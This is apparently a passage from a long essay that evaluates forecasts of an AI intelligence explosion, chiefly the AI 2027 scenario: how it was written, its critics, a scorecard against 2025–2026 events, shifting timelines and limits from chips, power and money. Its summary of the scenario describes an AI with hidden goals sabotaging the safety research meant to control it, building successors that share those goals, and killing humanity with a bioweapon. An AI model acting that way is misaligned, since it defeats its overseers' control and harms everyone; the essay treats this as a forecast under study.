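Forecasters can still be scored on the steps towards a singularity. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion by 2030 should be willing to predict how much of AI companies' research will be automated by 2028, and a sceptic should be willing to give a different number. A few years of such forecasts would show which of them understands AI research better. If they agreed on every step and disagreed only about what comes next, their records would not help us choose between them.

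Kurzweil's bet with Kapor will be settled by the end of 2029. If Kurzweil wins, he will have correctly predicted, thirty years ahead, that a machine could imitate a person, which would be a better result than any in the table of his scores. But a win would not show whether human life will change irreversibly around 2045.

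## A scenario tested against events: AI 2027

Most forecasters give a date or a probability, but a forecast can also be a detailed story that people check against events. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027, and in one of the two endings AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Critics called it fiction, but the team said its goal was predictive accuracy. By December 2026, enough of the dates had passed to check part of the story.

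### How the team wrote it

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project. To avoid singling out a real company, he and his colleagues invented OpenBrain, an American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind it, and DeepCent, a Chinese one.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's models get better at programming through 2026 and speed up its research. In early 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model, which narrows the company's lead. AI takes over all of OpenBrain's coding, then the rest of its research, and becomes superintelligent about a year after taking over the coding. Meanwhile, staff find signs that the AI has goals of its own and is sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control. A committee of officials and company executives votes on whether to slow down.

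The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, which the team considered more likely, OpenBrain carries on, and its AI designs successors that share its own goals. Governments come to depend on these systems, robots build more robots, and the AI releases a biological weapon once it no longer needs people. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer design, which works.

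The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When it reached an ending, it threw the draft away and started again. The team extrapolated trends in computing power and AI abilities, ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

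In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a shorter scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". In it he predicted models that reason in writing before they answer, US restrictions on exports of AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate". That is a good reason to take his next scenario seriously, but it is one success, and it didn't test his ability to predict an intelligence explosion because the earlier scenario didn't include one.

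The year in the title has caused a lot of confusion. It was the single year in which the team thought the intelligence explosion was most likely, not the team's median forecast, which is the date by which it has a 50 per cent chance of having happened. Suppose someone gives 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, 12 per cent to 2029, 10 per cent to 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total does not pass 50 per cent until 2030.

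In *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander and others on the team had later medians, and he suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning they saw roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving that quickly. But the scenario's introduction calls it the team's "best guess" and had no note about medians until November 2025, so readers who took the title as the expected date made an understandable mistake.

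### The charge of fiction

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the scenario "Big Tech fan fiction". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) quotes both. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, a newsletter article, calls the scenario speculative fiction "dressed up as rigorous analysis".

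The label "fan fiction" suggests the scenario flatters the AI companies. It does make them the most important institutions in the world, although it also has their product kill humanity. Marcus is right that the scenario isn't science, since much of it depends on judgement that nobody could replicate. But like Vinge's essay, and unlike a novel, it gives dates and figures that events could prove wrong. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Marcus also argues that stories of doom distract people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. That could be true even if the scenario is accurate, so the claim needs its own evidence.

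The complaint about rigour is stronger, because the scenario came with long technical appendices. One was a model of when AI would fully automate coding. It started from METR's time horizons, and its two main inputs were how fast they would grow and how long they would need to be for full automation.

Eli Lifland, who did much of the modelling, explained the first input in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He had assigned a 45 per cent probability to exponential growth, 45 per cent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and 10 per cent to slower growth. The superexponential curve can reach infinity on a particular date, like von Foerster's population equation, and that date depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure.

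For example, suppose that the first doubling takes four months. (The real model measures progress in computing power and efficiency instead of months, but the arithmetic is similar.)

| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 year 8 months |
| 10% | 3 years 4 months |
| 1% | 33 years |
| 0% (exponential) | Never |

The second input matters less once the curve is steep. If each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last, a horizon of one hour grows to about six months of full-time work in 26 months, and to about 500 years of work nine months after that. With this curve, people who disagree by a factor of a thousand about the horizon full automation requires would give dates less than a year apart.

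Lifland's argument for the steeper curve is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. Its horizon will then be infinite, which exponential growth can never produce. He also thinks that an AI that can do a 100-year task would need few extra skills to do a 500-year one. This is a reasonable case that the curve will bend upwards at some point, but, as his interviewer pointed out, it doesn't show that the bend will come in 2027 rather than 2053. Lifland agreed that the shape of the curve was very hard to set and called this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had chosen the numbers mostly by asking himself how much harder each jump in length would be. He gave some weight to past data, but said that his belief in an eventual upward bend did not depend much on that data.

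A long critique of the model appeared in 2025, and one of the forecasters accepted some of its points and promised changes to the write-up. But the scenario's date did not come from the model, so disproving the model would not disprove the date. Lifland said that the team finished the timeline forecast fairly late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning. The team did use the forecasts of computing power and of the AI's goals to write the story. The appendices therefore support some parts of the scenario much better than others, and a reader could easily miss which parts are better supported.

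### Ten likely steps

If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, that rises to about 35 per cent. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, including a theft, a leak, a committee vote and a treaty between two AI systems.

The steps partly depend on one another, which makes the whole story more likely. Lifland argued that if AI fully automates coding soon, that suggests each improvement requires less computing power and research than people thought, so superintelligence should also follow sooner. If the first five steps each have an 80 per cent chance, and each of the other five has a 95 per cent chance once those have happened, the probability of the whole story is about 25 per cent. That is more than double the first figure, but the story still probably won't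 happen as written.

Lifland accepts this. He told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, and that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its chosen level of detail. On the most important questions, such as whether AI would develop its own goals and how far governments would get involved, they wrote what they thought most likely. For the rest, they picked something specific that they knew was probably wrong. He recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals the AI has in the story.

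He thinks the detail is worth it because it gives people something definite to disagree with, and because the team learned from writing it. For example, they tried for some time to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes longer than a few months, but could not make the world politics seem realistic. They took this as a sign that a long slowdown would be hard to arrange. Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no war would follow the script.

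He also pointed out that always choosing the most likely event produces an unrealistically dull story. If some extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will always leave it out. But it has a 52 per cent chance of happening at least once in two years. A realistic scenario therefore has to include some unlikely events, and critics can object to each of them.

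This is a good defence of the scenario as a planning exercise, but a weaker defence of it as a forecast, because a reader needs to know which parts the team would bet on. Extra detail also tends to make a story feel more likely, although it can only lower the story's probability. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Lifland counted it as an advantage that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, but readers should discount that feeling.

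### The first twenty months

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
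| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | A curve from the timeline model | 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times the curve first published |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Well behind |
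| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, except perhaps the largest training run |

Two figures appear for coding tasks because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was slightly faster than a typical curve from the model, but a third slower than the published graph. On SWE-bench, the team expected the best score to rise 13 points from 72 per cent, but it rose only 2.5.

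The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. The team averaged by category, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but seven of them were about computing power, which the team considered less informative about AI's abilities. It therefore led with the less flattering figure, which Kurzweil did not do when he graded his own predictions.

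Some of the correct qualitative predictions were easy to make, since several sentences about how companies train their models were already true in April 2025, as the team acknowledged. AI 2027 was clearly wrong to give OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months, because the top American companies were at most about two months apart. This error matters because the slowdown ending depends on one company having time to spare.

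The team turned the 65 per cent into a forecast. In the scenario, the final acceleration runs from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or roughly the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. This assumes the world is following the scenario's path, but more slowly. The team's instructions include checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but give no rule for deciding when that has happened. Without one, a missed date can always count as a delay, much as Kurzweil marked late predictions "essentially correct".

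By August the estimate had risen to about 75 per cent. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the method. But the two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the team had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including one of its worst misses, the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

The biggest error by then was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the team was using. The team thought it might have chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed a bigger subject than a year earlier. It also marked down the section "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a high priority. AI 2027 was about right that the best Chinese models would trail the best American ones by six months.

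Johannes Haus, a consultant, keeps an independent tracker of the scenario's predictions. In April 2026 he had 53 of them, and rated 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The 27 rated confirmed, ahead or on track were 51 per cent of the total. They were 61 per cent of the testable predictions, and 87 per cent if the "emerging" ones are also left out. Haus noticed that predictions about security and government tended to come true early, while those about benchmarks and computing power tended to run late.

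The most commonly cited example is hacking. In the scenario, a model trained to write code also becomes a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and the company limited access to about 40 organisations. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this with the scenario, in which OpenBrain keeps a dangerous model to itself in January 2027. FutureSearch's forecasters were the most cautious contributors to the original timeline forecast, so they had no obvious reason to judge the scenario generously.

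FutureSearch's other parallels are looser. In the scenario, OpenBrain works closely with the Pentagon, and in 2027 it sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its terms, while OpenAI expanded its own Pentagon contract. FutureSearch counts both the dispute and the partnership as resemblances. The scenario is so detailed that a reader can find something in it to match most news. FutureSearch admitted that it could not measure how many details were right, and it moved its own forecast for a superhuman coder only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

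MIT Technology Review ran its own check on 9 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary, the magazine found the scenario largely correct about revenue, AI's electricity use, data centre spending, and coding and hacking abilities. If anything, the revenue figure was too low. The scenario has OpenBrain earning $35 billion in 2026, and Anthropic had nearly reached that by October.

Predictions about society did much worse. The stock market had not risen by 30 per cent, and no crowd of 10,000 had protested against AI in Washington, though measures against data centres did well in the midterm elections. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the promised productivity gains had not arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology thesis implies this pattern, in which AI's abilities advance faster than its effects. The lag also matters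 for the scenario's story, in which governments and the public react to AI within months.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The team has published new dates several times since the scenario came out, and has changed the milestones along the way. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is harder to achieve, because the company would have to prefer AI working alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

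| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

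The AI Futures Project's new *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

Newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasts the scenario's date of 2027 with coding automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. This exaggerates the change, because 2027 was a most likely year and the later dates are medians. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published a clarification in January 2026. Longterm Wiki describes the shifts it tracks as gradual.

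Three months later the forecast dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, mainly that time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had impressed him. If horizons simply double every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lowering it may be sensible, but it means the earlier date partly reflects an easier threshold as well as faster progress.

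In August the team added two new methods, one based on revenue and the other, its favourite, on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over their unaided speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. On those guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, it would arrive in November 2027.

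All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the same person had guessed the inputs for all three. According to a footnote, the forecasters might also have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In response, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier on 10 November. They calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. In February, this had been one of the measures on which the scenario did worst. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.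 In August, Lifland had given only a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder, an easier milestone, by June 2027.

### Honest updating or a model that fits anything

According to the same post, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive, gave a probability below 4 per cent to an AI speed-up that large by November 2026. That is awkward for the model, but it also answers the charge that the model could fit anything, since such a model would not have given that speed-up so low a probability.

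Other signs point to honest updating. The team published its misses and the 4 per cent figure itself, and its dates moved both earlier and later. A group that always moved its date in the same direction would look suspicious, because forecasters who use evidence well would already have made any revision they could predict.

The size of the latest move is easier to question. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and raises it to 50 per cent after a new report. That increase is correct if the report was four times as likely to appear in a world where the milestone arrives in 2027 as in one where it doesn't. A factor of four is hard to justify here, because METR's estimate was uncertain and readers could see little of the evidence for its cause.

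Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people overreacted. When researchers become more productive, their company would naturally give them more computing power for experiments, and this probably caused part of the acceleration. If growth in that computing power had doubled, it alone could have made progress 1.24 times as fast. He also cites a survey in which the typical OpenAI researcher would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the newest AI instead of an older model. He calculates that this implies AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast, far less than Anthropic's staff reported.

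His best objection concerns the step from automated research to AI that beats experts at everything. Sceptics have long said that this step needs data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. Evidence that AI research has sped up has no bearing on that claim. But the team's model treats the step as one more research milestone, so the same evidence brings forward the predicted dates for both automated research and AI that beats experts.

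Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revision went in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 per cent. He considers much of the updating overdue because the companies had been describing their internal pace for months. According to Newsroom America, the Forecasting Research Institute gives a 26 per cent chance that automated research will produce a "fast year" for AI by the end of 2027.

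After the surprise, the team also did not fully allow for the chance that its model was wrong. It ran the model many times and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But the model had given the speed-up only a 4 per cent chance, so people should also trust the model less. Suppose someone was 80 per cent confident in the model, and thought that if it was wrong, a better one would have given the speed-up a 20 per cent chance. Their confidence should fall to about 44 per cent. Lifland and his colleagues partly allowed for this by making simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and by looking for reasons why the model had failed. They did not reach a firm conclusion.

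So the model can fail, but its inputs can be chosen quite freely, and they have changed after each surprise. I would treat the dates as the opinions of well-informed people who show their working, not as the output of a tested model. Some of these opinions are also easier to prove wrong than others. In August, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by October 2070, so hardly anything that happens in the next forty years could prove him wrong. Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027 and April 2030.

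The condition attached to the dates also gives the forecasters leeway. Since August the team has assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and it admitted that it had been unclear about this before. The condition is reasonable, because a forecaster of technology need not also forecast politics. But Lifland and his colleagues are urging companies to pause or slow down. If the companies listen, nobody will be able to score the forecast, and even a partial slowdown would leave room for argument about what would have happened without it.

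The scenario has held up best on revenue, data centres and coding, where it mostly extends trends that were visible in April 2025. One *AI 2027* author agreed with a sceptic about much of the rest. In a reply to the sceptic's forum post, *My AI predictions for 2027*, he accepted that AI would probably still be unable to make important scientific breakthroughs at the end of 2027, except by accident. In mathematics, AI exceeded that forecast a year early.

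The scenario places the intelligence explosion, the theft of the model and the vote on slowing down in 2027 or later. These events may be harder to check because most of them happen in secret. MIT Technology Review also warned that companies may stop releasing their best models once these are worth more as internal tools than as products. In the scenario, the public learns of the danger only because an employee quits and leaks a memo to the New York Times.

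## Evidence from studies of labour, energy, chips and capital

In *AI 2027*, the data centres need gigawatts of power, most of the chips come from Taiwan, and a committee votes on whether to carry on. Many critics complain that singularity forecasts leave such things out. Their argument has three premises:

1. Stories about the singularity present technology as developing by its own logic.
2. In fact, technology depends on labour, capital, energy, minerals, chips and law, which people control.
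3. Leaving these conditions out makes choices that people could dispute look inevitable.

Someone could expect superintelligence in 2028 and still accept every premise of the argument. The argument is therefore a different objection from the claim that the singularity is fiction, although critics often make both.

### Strong and weak determinism

The first premise is that these stories are technologically determinist. In the strong version of determinism, inventions follow one another whatever people want, and no law or vote can change their course. In the weak version, technology gathers momentum because changing direction gets expensive once companies have built factories and trained engineers, but people can still affect how fast it develops, what form it takes and who benefits.

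Nuclear power is evidence against the strong version. French and Italian engineers worked with the same physics, but France gets around two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and Italy shut its reactors down after a 1987 referendum.

Few writers on the singularity hold the strong version consistently. Vinge wrote that the singularity will happen if it can, because competition would defeat any ban. That claim depends on the incentives of governments and companies, so it could become false if those incentives changed. *The Singularity Is Near* includes the heading "The Inevitability of a Transformed Future", but in the same book Kurzweil asked for billions of dollars of public spending on defences against dangerous technologies. He also supported temporary bans in special cases, like the one biologists agreed on for some genetic engineering in the 1970s. Such spending and bans would be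 pointless if nobody could change the outcome.

In an open letter to Ban Ki-moon, then head of the United Nations, supporters of the singularity asked for help with their programme. A Marxist critique of Kurzweil in the journal Insurgent Notes similarly argues that this request implies the programme might not happen without help.

### What the critics think is hidden

The critics disagree about what these stories hide. Davis (2021) argues in *Whose Singularity?* that they hide a desire for power and immortality. He says that Kurzweil, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Peter Thiel hope to escape death by merging with machines, and that this would let a small elite keep its wealth forever. He also warns of "corporate sovereignty", in which corporations could become the final authority over social life, beyond the control of any state. He thinks this is possible but not probable,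 and hopes that public debate can prevent it.

Davis's evidence is mostly about what rich men want. Google's investment arm founded a company in 2013 to "solve" death, and Thiel has supported artificial islands outside any country's territory. These desires may explain part of Kurzweil's appeal in Silicon Valley, but ordinary profit would be enough to explain why companies develop AI. Davis also defines the singularity as a merger of people and machines, so much of his criticism does not apply to Good's version. The Pentagon's decision to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk suggests that governments still have a lot of power over AI companies.

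For her book *Atlas of AI*, also published in 2021, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, visited places such as a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. She argues that AI is an industry made of minerals, fuel and human work, not an abstract intelligence.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from harm AI is already doing. He also describes a "manufacture of inevitability". He argues that a prediction of AGI in five to 20 years is close enough to justify huge investments now but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. That is a reasonable complaint about a date like 2045, but not about the AI 2027 team's latest forecast, which gives a better-than-even chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

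O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from present harms because laws and public bodies concentrate on hypothetical systems. He cites President Biden's executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Act. But he acknowledges that the order also covered civil rights and labour, and that the AI Act tries to regulate present harms. Lawmakers can evidently address present harms and hypothetical systems in one document, so he would need to show that they would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

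Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, concentrates on the language people use about AI. He thinks that saying AI takes jobs protects the organisations whose managers decide to cut them, and that calling a system autonomous protects the company or public authority that chose its purpose and could change it. He also thinks fear of mass unemployment helps employers keep wages low.

Rehak and Davis weaken their case by combining it with claims about what AI cannot do. Rehak wrote that language models can only imitate the style of texts, but by the end of 2026 they were settling famous open problems in mathematics. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim, because a manager who replaces staff with a very capable machine has still made a decision.

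These essays give few figures for wages, electricity or chips. Much of the quantitative evidence for the critics' second premise, that technology depends on material conditions, comes from investors and forecasters who need to know whether data centres will open on time.

### Who does the work

Companies train language models partly on human judgements of the models' answers, and much of this work goes to contractors in poorer countries. In January 2023 TIME reported that an outsourcing firm working for OpenAI had given Kenyan workers take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text. This is good evidence about one contract, but it doesn't show what data workers typically earn.

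O'Sullivan writes that hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at the worst material online so that AI systems can learn to filter it, and that many suffer psychological harm. He doesn't break down that total, and some of this work is for social media rather than for the models in singularity forecasts.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a different kind of data work, in which OpenBrain pays people in early 2027 to record themselves solving long tasks. They estimate in a note that this would take about 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour, or $4 billion a year. Each would earn at least fifty times as much per hour as the Kenyan workers. The scenario describes only this well-paid work, but both kinds could exist at once, since a model may need a programmer's expertise for one task and a low-paid worker's judgement about offensive text for another.

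The claim that people control the labour behind AI is true of some people much more than others. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave together, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman got his job back. The staff had this power because OpenAI could not easily replace them. But a company can usually find someone else to label text, and O'Sullivan describes Amazon warehouses where software sets workers' routes and dismisses those who fall behind.

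Wages also affect how quickly employers adopt AI. Insurgent Notes cites Marx's point that a machine has to compete with the cost of the labour it replaces. If a robot costs $10 an hour to run, an employer who pays workers $30 an hour has a good reason to buy it, but one who pays $5 does not. Low wages could therefore delay automation in one country for years after the same technology has spread through another.

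### Electricity and water

US data centres needed 31 gigawatts of power in 2025, and Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts 66 gigawatts in 2027. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The bank expected only 50 to 60 per cent of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time, because of delays and cancellations. It also expected the effects to vary by region. For example, the Mid-Atlantic states face a higher risk of unreliable supply, while Texas and Georgia plan to build more power stations.

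The largest data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, according to Epoch AI's ranking by power capacity. Its computing equipment alone could draw an estimated 946 megawatts. O'Sullivan writes that xAI releases 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants into the air of Boxtown, a largely Black working-class community in Memphis, though he doesn't say over what period. National figures for power demand don't show such effects on people who live next to the generators.

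Altman gives a much smaller number. He writes that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, as much as an oven uses in a little over a second, and about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. At that rate, a billion queries a day would need an average of 14 megawatts.

But according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI was using 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024. By Altman's figure, even five billion queries a day would account for only about an eighth of that. The comparison is rough because companies don't use all their capacity all the time, but much of the rest must go to model training, research and other products. Altman's figure may be right, and it can help a person decide whether to feel guilty about asking ChatGPT something, but a town can't use it to work out how much water or power a data centre will need on the hottest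 day of the year.

Greater efficiency does not necessarily reduce total electricity use. Rehak gives the example of AI that cuts the cost of cooling data centres. Companies may then find it profitable to build more of them, so total use rises. Economists call this a rebound effect.

### Chips and export controls

Only a few companies can make the best AI chips. Factories print circuits on silicon discs called wafers, and then an advanced packaging process connects the processors to stacks of very fast memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture and packaging, and South Korea's SK Hynix is the largest maker of the memory. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, puts TSMC's market share at about 90 per cent and SK Hynix's at about 60 per cent.

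Dean estimated how fast the world could produce AI chips by finding the slowest step. Packaging and memory limited production more than wafers did, since AI chips used only about 3 per cent of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. He expected capacity for both to double each year, but lowered his estimate to 1.65-fold growth because each generation of chips is harder to make. He also expected a given area of chip to become 1.35 times as powerful each year. Together, these increases would multiply the world's AI computing power by about 2.25 a year.

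The projection has been fairly accurate. Dean's figures for yearly production imply growth of about 2.3-fold a year from 2024 to 2027. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slightly faster than Dean expected but well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023.

The United States restricts exports of the best of these chips to China, and *AI 2027* treats the restrictions as a serious obstacle that smugglers partly get around. In the scenario, China adds computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in the year to mid-2026, and 30 per cent of it is smuggled. Those figures are guesses, but the smuggling seems to be real. PBS News reported in December 2026 that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had told a Senate hearing that computers with the company's chips were probably reaching buyers illegally.

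Critics such as Davis and O'Sullivan object to the concentration of power in a few companies, but that concentration also makes AI easier to control. One company in Taiwan makes most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could slow the whole industry. If thousands of workshops could make them, Vinge would probably be right that no ban could work. Better software would gradually weaken the governments' hold, since it lets developers do more with the same chips.

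### Money and ownership

Dean projected that the world would spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Furman's estimate for data centres in the United States alone, about $840 billion a year by late 2026, is higher than Dean's 2026 figure, but it is not limited to AI.

Companies increasingly borrow this money. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to a Reuters report from November of that year, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. A failure at one company can then quickly hurt its suppliers, customers and lenders.

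The risk depends on whether customers will eventually pay enough. Uptime Intelligence's *Gen AI power consumption set to double in 2026* (2025) reports that data centre executives had noticed a gap between companies' spending on infrastructure and their earnings from the AI applications running on it. Revenue has since grown faster than most forecasters expected, but so has spending. If lenders lost confidence, construction could slow sharply even if the technology kept improving at the same pace.

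The companies that train the best-known models don't own most AI computers. OpenAI rents its computing power, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than four million H100 chips at the end of 2025. That was less than a quarter of the world's total if Dean's projection of 18 million was about right. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI computing power, but rented some of it out or used it for other products.

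Dean projected that the share that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use would rise from 11 per cent at the end of 2024 to 43 per cent at the end of 2027. He labelled the projection uncertain, and part of it depends on the scenario's assumption that one company pulls ahead.

Ownership matters because owners can refuse to supply what they own. Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI's board in 2023, but it was the company's main funder and supplied most of its computers. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but his return shows that it could not make the decision last without the support of the company's staff and its main supplier. O'Sullivan goes further and concludes that the dispute "was never about saving humanity" and was only about profit. Altman's return doesn't establish this, since employees may have had several reasons for supporting him.

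### A checklist for three texts

The critics' first premise is that these stories present technology as developing by its own logic. If that is true, it should be visible in the texts. The table compares Kurzweil's 2005 book, Altman's 2025 essay, and *AI 2027* with Dean's supplement.

| Condition | Kurzweil | Altman | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Prices over about a century | Mentioned, no figures | Output, bottlenecks and market shares |
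| Power | World supply, by source | Use per query | Gigawatts, by year |
| Money | $1 trillion a year on computation | Mentioned, no sum | Spending and revenue, by year |
| Workers | How work will change | Job losses | Job losses and 20,000 data workers |
| Ownership | A short reply about rich and poor | A hope that access will be wide | Shares by company and country |
| Law | Regulation, partly as a cause of delay | General terms only | Export controls and emergency powers |
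| Opposition | Arguments against giving up technologies | None | Protests, polls and a committee vote |

Of these forecasts, Altman's short essay is the most open to the charge of leaving out chips, power and money, and *AI 2027* is the least. Dean calculated that AI would use about 3.5 per cent of US power capacity by the end of 2027. Kurzweil also covered these subjects better than his critics usually admit. A long extract in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil on future energy* starts with the world's power supply, about 14 trillion watts, of which oil provided 33 per cent, coal 25 per cent and gas 20 per cent.

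A forecast can quantify the resources it depends on without treating their supply as something people decide. For example, it can give many figures for chips and dollars and still assume that somebody will always choose to buy more chips. Kurzweil knew how much energy the world used, but he expected better solar panels and fuel cells to solve the problem of supplying it, and left little for voters to decide.

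Workers appear in all three texts mainly as people whose jobs will change or disappear, not as people who make AI possible. Altman imagines that people will have to build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots would then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. The critics are right that he does not discuss who these people are, what they earn or whether they might refuse.

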